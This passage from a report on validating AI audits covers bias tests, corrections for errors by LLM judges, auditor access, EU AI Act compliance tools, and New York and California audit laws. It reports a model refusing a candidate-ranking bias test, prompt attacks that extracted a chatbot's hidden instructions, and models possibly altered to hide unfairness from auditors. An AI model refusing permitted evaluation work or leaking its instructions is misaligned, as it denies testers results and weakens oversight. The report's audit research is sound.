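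Guey and colleagues also examined convergent validity by comparing how eight of their tests ranked the models. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), the tests scored 0.07, while random rankings averaged 0.12. Adding the weaker models made some tests more reliable but did not make the tests agree, which suggests that they measure different things.

The direction of the bias depended on the test format. Models favoured women when choosing between equally qualified candidates, but followed male stereotypes when writing freely about people in various occupations. This fits Lum and colleagues' finding that a short benchmark predicted little about bias in longer texts. The study ranked only nine models, so it can rule out strong agreement between tests but not weak agreement. Guey and colleagues also used their own rebuilt versions of the tests, and the originals might give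 different results. Still, a buyer who picks the vendor with the best score on one bias test has little reason to expect that another test would support the choice.

Guey and colleagues ranked nine models instead of ten because Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between job candidates based on their names. Counting a refusal as "unbiased" would reward a model for not answering, but excluding the model leaves out a response that may have been right. They recommend reporting refusals separately.

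*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that it helps to know whether a poor test lacks validity or reliability. Adding questions may fix an unreliable test but not one that measures the wrong thing, though such a test might suit another purpose. Validity is a concern well beyond bias testing. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, called for better practices and published a checklist for people who design new benchmarks.

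### Do the scores match harm in use?

For a regulator, predictive validity may be the most important part of validation. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a health-care tool understated Black patients' needs because they had records of the patients' actual health. A similar study of a bias test might use it to score 30 hiring tools before release, then a year later compare the scores with the tools' interview rates for equally qualified men and women.

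Such a study has a selection problem. If companies release only the tools that pass, all 30 may have impact ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, and even a good test would predict little within such a narrow range. One solution is to run tools that failed the test alongside human recruiters without acting on the tools' recommendations. Researchers could then compare the recommendations of passing and failing tools for the same applicants without harming anyone.

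### When the grader is a language model

Many chatbot tests rely on a judge model, which adds its own errors to the result. IMDA advises testers to choose an evaluator that suits the question. Fixed rules are cheap and give the same answer every time, so they work well for exact matches, but they miss paraphrases and unusual spellings. A general language model can judge open-ended replies, but it may be inconsistent, prefer longer answers or have the same weakness being tested. A model trained for the task is more consistent but may not work well outside it. IMDA says automated evaluators should supplement expert judgement, and experts should check a sample of their results.

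Suppose a judge model reviews 10,000 replies for personal data and flags 600 of them, or 6%. Earlier checks against human labels showed that its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.97. The flags include both real violations and false alarms:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

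true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here it is 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations (about 390) | 312 | 78 |
| Sound replies (about 9,610) | 288 | 9,322 |

Only about 52% of the flags are right, because real violations are rare. The correction improves the estimate of the overall rate, but it doesn't show which 288 flags are wrong, so a person still has to review the flags.

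*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used a Claude model to judge whether an AI agent's stored memories had made its replies unsafe. The paper compared the model's judgments with human labels on 855 cases. The model caught all 81 real problems but also raised 80 false alarms.

### The uncertainty that a judge adds

The judge's error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the result:

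standard error = √(A + B + C) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

- A = flag rate × (1 − flag rate) ÷ number of replies tested
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ number of sound replies that people labelled
- C = true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ number of violations that people labelled

If people labelled 200 sound replies and 100 violations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.9% to 6.9%. With 1,000 sound replies, it narrows to between 2.4% and 5.4%. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which shifts these figures slightly. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would be much narrower, from 5.5% to 6.5%, but it would exclude the best estimate of 3.9%.

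Suppose a rule allows violations in at most 5% of replies. The chatbot's raw flag rate is above this limit, and the corrected estimate is below it. Neither interval based on the correction lies entirely below 5%, so the tester has not verified compliance. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test that limits the chance of wrongly certifying a model while allowing for the judge's errors.

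Testers also have to choose carefully which replies people label. If people label only the flagged replies, testers can measure how many flags are right but not how many violations the judge missed. A random sample of 1,000 replies would contain only about 39 violations, so testers may need to plant or collect more of them to measure sensitivity.

Human labels might be better used to measure the violation rate directly than to check an automated judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same number of labels, using people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers. None of the seven judges they tried was accurate enough to give a more precise result than human labels alone, although a judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

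### How judges go wrong

A judge's error rates can change with the system it grades. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), a judge of hate speech disagreed with people on 12.4% of 900 texts overall, but on 36% of those written by OPT, an older model. Correcting one model's score using the judge's error rates on another model can therefore make a comparison between models less accurate.

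Suppose chatbot A leaks personal data in 4% of its replies and chatbot B in 2%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 for both, but its specificity is 0.97 for A and only 0.93 for B, perhaps because B often gives made-up example addresses. The judge flags 6.1% of A's replies and 8.5% of B's. If a tester corrects both figures using A's error rates, the estimates are 4.0% for A and 7.1% for B, so B looks much worse than A even though it leaks half as often.

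Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Because the correction divides by this score, a low score magnifies any mismatch. Fiedler recommends measuring the score separately for each model being compared, and treating all estimates with caution if it is low.

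High overall agreement with people can hide an automated judge's failure to catch violations. If 4% of replies contain violations, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people 96% of the time. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that judges correctly accepted over 96% of valid outputs but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. They propose using several judges and letting a minority veto an output. For example, if three independent judges each catch 25% of invalid outputs, rejecting any output that at least one of them flags would catch 58%. If each also wrongly rejects 4% of valid outputs, the group would wrongly reject about 12%. Real judges tend to miss the same violations, so the gain would probably be smaller.

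Other studies show how much the errors depend on the judge and the subject:

- On human-rights questions, three of the four judges in *UDHRBench* (2026) missed more violations than they wrongly flagged. One missed about 14 for every false alarm in its basic setting, while ChatGPT raised more false alarms than it missed violations.
- *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better with explicit harms such as violence.
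- *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time, but less often in Igbo, a Nigerian language.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's ratings of answers correlated with people's average ratings at only 0.42 for how helpful the answers were and 0.56 for how technical they were. Individual people agreed with one another even less. Testers should therefore report how often their human labellers disagreed and how they settled those cases.

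### Testing the metrics of explanation quality

Nobody can label most explanations as faithful or unfaithful, because nobody knows exactly how a large model reached its output. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) presents MetaQuantus, a framework for testing faithfulness metrics without such labels. It checks whether a metric's scores stay steady under small changes that shouldn't matter and shift under large random changes that should.

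Suppose a metric gives an explanation a faithfulness score of 0.80. The tester first adds barely visible noise to the input image. The score should stay close to 0.80, and a metric that drops to 0.45 is too fragile to use. The tester then scrambles the model's learned weights, which should clearly change the score. If the score stays at 0.79, the metric doesn't respond to the model at all.

A metric could pass both checks and still measure something other than faithfulness. The *Pando* models provide a stronger but narrower check, because their designers know which facts each model uses. A tester can give a metric one explanation that names the right facts and another that names the wrong ones, then count how often the metric scores the right one higher. The result would apply mainly to small models that follow simple rules.

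### What does an outside tester need to see?

A sound test can give a misleading result if the company under test supplies the data. Suppose an employer selected 250 of 500 men and 180 of 500 women, an impact ratio of 0.72. If the employer leaves 60 rejected women out of the file because their applications were "incomplete", the women's selection rate rises from 36% to 41% and the ratio rises to 0.82. An auditor who sees only the file will calculate 0.82 correctly and pass the employer. The company may also supply a version of the model that differs from the one it uses.

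The access that an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish.

| What the auditor wants to check | Access needed |
|---|---|
| How the system answers the auditor's own cases | Permission to query the version in use |
| How it treated real applicants | Complete decision records and group membership |
| Whether a membership inference attack raises false alarms | Training records and comparable records left out of training |
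| Whether an explanation is faithful | Permission to change inputs and rerun the model, and sometimes its internal signals |
| Whether the test would find a fault in this system | A copy in which to plant faults |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need access to a system's inner workings and to information about how the company built and uses it, as well as the ability to send queries and read answers. This access lets them attack the system more effectively and look for the causes of problems as well as the symptoms.

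*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats queries as the minimum for an informative audit and emphasises that they provide direct evidence of how a particular system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. In the *Pando* results, internal access added nothing when the models' explanations were truthful, and even when they were not, the best tools added only a few percentage points. However, an auditor can't know in advance whether a model's explanations are truthful, and some checks in the table are impossible with queries alone.

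Companies object that giving auditors more than query access could expose trade secrets and personal data. The concern is reasonable, but limiting auditors to queries does not remove it. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) warns that some query-based audits could let someone reconstruct the model, and that a company might change its model's behaviour to hide unfairness from the auditor. Zero-knowledge proofs keep the model secret, but they verify only properties chosen in advance, so they don't help an auditor look for unexpected faults.

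Auditors could instead work on the company's own computers, under a duty of confidentiality, and take away only the results. They could validate their tests there too. An auditor might plant biases of several sizes in some copies of the model, leave others unchanged, and have a colleague who doesn't know which is which run the test on all of them. The auditor could then report how large a bias had to be for the test to detect it in that system.

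## What have compliance tools and mandatory audits delivered in practice?

Many tools that companies use to check compliance are questionnaires. The developer answers questions about an AI system and gets back a legal category, a list of duties or a score, without the system being tested. Other tools do run tests, and a few laws require or encourage audits by outsiders. There is little evidence on how well these tools and audits work, and much of it comes from the people who built the tools.

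### Checkers that find the legal category

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public tools, chosen from 45 candidates partly by popularity. One had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and the European Commission provides another. The table shows how many tools of each kind cover the articles most relevant to bias, privacy and explainability.

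| Kind of tool | Tools | Banned and high-risk uses (Articles 5 and 6) | Data and bias (Article 10) | Transparency (Article 13) | Accuracy and security (Article 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire that adapts to the answers | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed questionnaire | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Technical analysis | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Ten of the 12 cover banned and high-risk uses, but only four or five cover each of Articles 9 to 15, which contain most of the testable duties. A few questions can establish that a system ranks job applicants and is therefore high-risk, but checking whether its training data are representative requires the data. The chatbots' coverage looks broad because they can discuss an article when asked, so their coverage may depend on how the user words the question.

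A questionnaire that ends by classifying a system as "high-risk" may have done all it was designed to do. The user then knows which duties apply, but still has to find out whether the system meets them.

Tao and colleagues also ran six invented cases, including a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, through each of the eight questionnaires, producing 48 reports. The average report length ranged from 46 words with one questionnaire to 1,023 with another. On average, 65% of a report's sentences contained a hedge, such as "may" or "if". Some hedging is appropriate, because the legal answer can depend on facts the tool doesn't have, but the reports often did not identify the missing fact. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 gave the user no practical instruction, and most of those restated a legal duty.

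Two of the 12 tools give a compliance score without making clear what it is based on. Such a score may come from the user's answers, or from matching a document against a checklist. Suppose a lender answers yes to 18 of 20 questions, including one on whether it has examined its data for bias. A tool that counts yes answers would show 90%, even if the examination had found severe bias. Tao and colleagues found no tool that explicitly checked whether the user's answers made sense before drawing a conclusion.

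Some tools also got the risk category wrong. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns law enforcement in public places. A custom version of ChatGPT wrongly classified a system as banned when running on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot correctly changed its answer from banned to high-risk after the user objected, but a persistent user might also be able to talk a chatbot out of a correct answer.

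Tao and colleagues give no overall error rate because they did not establish the legally correct answer for every report. They consider the tools suitable only for early orientation and warn that relying on them could create a false sense of compliance.

### Benchmarks matched to the Act

COMPL-AI, one of the two technical tools in that study, does use test results. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) presented it as the first translation of the EU AI Act into measurable requirements for language models. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, derived technical requirements from them, and matched each requirement to existing benchmarks where they could. They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each result is a number from 0 to 1, and the tool averages the results into a score for each principle.

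The models scored between 0.58 and 0.68 for diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Each score is an average of very different tests. Some, such as BBQ, test for stereotypes. Another tests whether a model's judgement of people's income depends on their sex, and another whether its recommendations change with the user's personal characteristics. A score of 0.68 therefore doesn't mean that a model treats 68% of people fairly. The Act sets no passing score.

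Every model got a perfect score for protecting personal data, which Guldimann and colleagues attribute to the benchmark. The benchmark gives a model some context, such as a person's name, and checks whether the model produces private details, such as that person's email address. They did not have most of the models' training data, so they used records from a public text collection that a given model might never have seen. Better tests exist, such as planting secrets in the training data, but an outsider can't run them on a finished model.

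These uninformative results still raise the overall scores. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score of 0.84 is the average of its scores for five principles, including 1.00 for privacy and data governance. Without that principle, its average falls to 0.80, and Llama 2-7B's falls from 0.72 to 0.65. The principle also includes a copyright benchmark, which Guldimann and colleagues consider largely ineffective too.

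The researchers left explainability without a score because they found no adequate way to measure it for language models. For the related duty to make outputs interpretable, they measured calibration, meaning whether a model that reports 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. Calibration helps users decide when to trust an answer, but even a perfectly calibrated model may give no reasons for its answers.

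All 12 models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the difficulty of interpreting them remains. Guldimann and colleagues could not translate their scores into verdicts on compliance without agreed standards. They did conclude that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because the providers had disclosed too little about training, which is much easier to establish than whether a fairness score is good enough.

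### Automatic checks before each release

Companies can also build compliance checks into their software release process. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a framework of this kind for generative AI, with 43 pass-or-fail criteria based on the EU AI Act. The criteria cover data records, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risk management and logging. Some apply before or during release, and others apply while the system is in use.

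The Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Paul and Nandy turn this into a number with a formula:

threshold = the higher of (floor) and (baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop it will accept. The floor is a minimum based on the state of the art, such as a published benchmark. Suppose a provider claims that its chatbot resists 95% of attacks, accepts a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 85%. The threshold is then 92%. If the provider had claimed 80%, the threshold would be the 85% floor.

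A provider can therefore lower its threshold, down to the floor, by claiming less. Without a harmonised standard, the provider usually sets the floor too. The software stores all three numbers and their sources so that an auditor can challenge them, which is an improvement on an unexplained limit. However, Paul and Nandy do not give the three numbers for their own trials.

For bias, the software runs paired tests that vary a personal detail, such as the user's age or income. It calculates eight measures for each reply:

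- how positive the advice is
- the balance between words of caution and words of opportunity
- how much the reply hedges
- how many direct recommendations it makes
- its reading level
- how many claims it makes per 100 tokens
- how often it refuses or adds a disclaimer
- how many explicit figures it gives

The system passes unless at least one of the eight differs significantly between groups, after a correction for repeated tests. Sending fewer requests makes passing easier, because differences are harder to detect in a smaller sample.

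The eight measures also assess style more than substance, so a chatbot could pass all of them while recommending a loan at 6% interest to one group and 8% to another in otherwise identical words. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the measures will miss some biases.

### Did the checks match a manual audit?

Paul and Nandy compared the software with manual audits of two company systems by teams of legal and engineering experts. One system was an advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day and was high-risk under the Act's category for assessing creditworthiness. The other wrote marketing text. The software reproduced all eight manual findings on the chatbot and all four on the marketing system. Auditing the chatbot with the software took 18 hours of work instead of 72, and people spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing the failures it flagged.

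| What the chatbot's operator lacked | What the automated checks showed |
|---|---|
| A risk review after each weekly rebuild of the document index | The rate of made-up information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% over three rebuilds |
| A record of the randomness setting used for each answer | Identical queries could get contradictory advice, with no way to trace why |
| Enough human review | Staff checked 50 of the 12,000 daily answers |
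| Tests against attacks | Attacks extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions 23% of the time and prohibited advice 8% of the time |
| Sources for some of the data used to adapt the model | A third of 42,000 training examples had no recorded source |
| Bias tests | Three of the eight measures varied with the user's implied background |
| A risk entry for an ability the model gained in training | The risk register listed 14 other risks |
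| A compliance review of changes to the chatbot's instructions | Staff had made three changes in eight weeks |

Every finding began with something missing, which software is well suited to detect. The manual auditors may have recorded only that nobody had tested for bias. If so, the software's agreement with them doesn't show that its eight measures detect bias as well as an expert would.

The sample of 12 findings is also small. Even if the findings were independent, matching all 12 would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 78%. Paul and Nandy do not report how many flags were wrong, and the result would still have been 12 out of 12 if the software had raised 30 more flags that the experts rejected. The 18 hours also appear to leave out the time spent writing the criteria and adapting them to each system.

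Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the findings depend on their own interpretation of the Act. They describe three as violations that could lead to penalties. Two of these concern human oversight and risk management, and the EU has since postponed those duties to December 2027 for systems like this chatbot. Their table also gives the software's coverage of Articles 8 to 15 as "43/43", but they wrote the 43 criteria themselves, and a different reading of those articles might require more.

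### Judging compliance from documents

Much of a compliance review consists of reading documents, which language models can do quickly. AIReg-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well they can judge compliance with the EU AI Act from technical documentation. It contains 120 excerpts from documentation for invented AI systems, and legal experts labelled each one for compliance. Close agreement with the experts would show that a model can interpret a description much as a lawyer would, but with a real system, someone would still have to check that the description was true.

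In *ComplianceAtlas*, Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026) at Amadeus, a travel technology company, tested software that looks for gaps in compliance questionnaires that companies have filled in. The software first applies fixed rules, such as comparing how long a company keeps its logs with the Act's six-month minimum. If the rules don't settle an ambiguous answer, a language model chooses from a fixed list of gaps.

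The test used 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. The reported scores imply that the software found 32 of these gaps and wrongly reported eight others. GPT-4o, which was given a description of each type of gap and a few examples, found 24 and wrongly reported 29 others. Both methods always identified the right general area, such as logging or accuracy, but the software was better at naming the exact problem. A company needs to know the exact problem to decide what to fix, because one that measures accuracy but has set no minimum needs a different remedy from one that stops measuring after release.

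The rules settled 68% of the cases without an error, which suggests that a simple comparison, where one is possible, works better than a general language model. But the researchers checked their list of gaps against real questionnaires while developing it, and they do not make clear whether those were separate from the test questionnaires. The software might therefore do worse on new ones. The test also included no gaps in interpretability or data governance, two of the areas most relevant to explainability and bias.

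The software and the experts could make the same mistake, as one answer that the researchers count as compliant shows. A company marks a fairness question "not applicable" and explains that its system does not use demographic data. The software accepts this, even though other inputs, such as postcodes, can stand in for demographic data. Comparing the software's results with the expert labels would not reveal the problem, because the labels are based on the same answer. Driouich and colleagues warn of "false assurance" and want qualified people to review the results.

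### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits, has produced the best-known evidence on compulsory audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 18 audits.

That is less than 5%, but it isn't a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools influence decisions enough for the law to apply. An employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have concluded that its recruiters keep enough control, or might be breaking the law. Outsiders usually can't tell which, and the study's title refers to this problem.

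The published audits are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.40 has good reason to stop using the tool, or to decide that the law doesn't cover it, before publishing the audit. If most published ratios are high, that may be because the tools are fair or because employers publish only good results.

The city has not filled this gap through enforcement. The responsible city agency examined 32 companies and found one apparent violation. When the New York State Comptroller reviewed the agency's work in December 2025, its auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

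Software could do part of the agency's job cheaply by searching employers' websites for audits every week. But searching careers pages would not reveal which employers use software to rank applicants. To find them, the city would need employers to declare the tools they use, including those they consider exempt.

### California's voluntary audits

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 (reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting the audits it covers from then on, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

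SB 813 defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs to comply with state law. It mentions neither bias nor privacy, but an audit could cover discrimination or personal data where another California law does. Even then, the auditor might confirm that an employer tests its hiring tool every quarter and investigates failures, but not establish that the tool treats applicants equally.

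According to a California Assembly committee analysis from July 2026, the audit in an earlier version of the bill was meant to "verify whether the AI system or model complies" with state law. By September, the definition covered only the controls around the system. Checking those controls is a more realistic task for an auditor when the law sets no threshold, but customers could easily mistake a good report on a company's procedures for a good report on its AI.

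California's SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit as a condition of developing or using AI in the state, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to the state's "new audit requirements". StateScoop reports that an Illinois law signed in July requires annual independent audits, but only of major frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. An employer that buys a hiring tool from a small vendor falls outside that description.

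California's legislators also reduced the weight an audit would carry in court. Under an early version of SB 813, if a certified system injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise (included in the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026). Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. The court can therefore ask which version of the system the auditor examined and whether the audit covered the fault that caused the harm.

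Under SB 813, the audited company may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Designated organisations must report every year on their standards, methods and any changes in their funding. They don't have to publish their findings, so the public could get less information than New York's employers have to post.

The two laws divided the industry. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

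### The case for cheap checks

Defenders of automated checks can point out that the alternative is often no check at all. The operator of Paul and Nandy's chatbot kept documentation and had people audit the system every quarter, but nobody had tested it for bias. When the software did, it found the largest differences between groups in how the chatbot presented risk and how firmly it recommended a course of action. Customers would be unlikely to notice these differences, because each customer sees only their own answers.

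Frequent checks also catch changes that an occasional audit would find late. The chatbot's operator rebuilt its document index every week, so a quarterly audit would come after about 13 rebuilds. The software detected the first rebuild by comparing digital fingerprints of the documents. The full set of pre-release checks adds about 45 minutes, so it is practical to run them after every significant change.

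False alarms are tolerable if people can review them quickly. Reviewing the chatbot's flagged failures took 14 hours, including any time spent on flags that proved wrong, or less than two hours for each of the eight findings. Even if only one flag in five were real and each took an hour to review, a company would spend five hours for every fault it found, which is little for a system that advises thousands of people a day.

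A similar argument supports the free questionnaires. A small company that learns from a questionnaire that its CV-screening tool is high-risk can then ask a lawyer or start testing. Even if the report was vague, the company is better off than one that never used a questionnaire.

This defence is weaker if companies use cheap checks to replace better ones. A manager who sees that a system has passed all 43 criteria may cancel the next manual audit and so miss faults that only people would have found. To measure that risk, researchers could plant faults in some of 30 systems and have experts audit all 30 without seeing the software's results. They could then count the faults that the software and the experts each missed, and how many of the software's flags the experts rejected.
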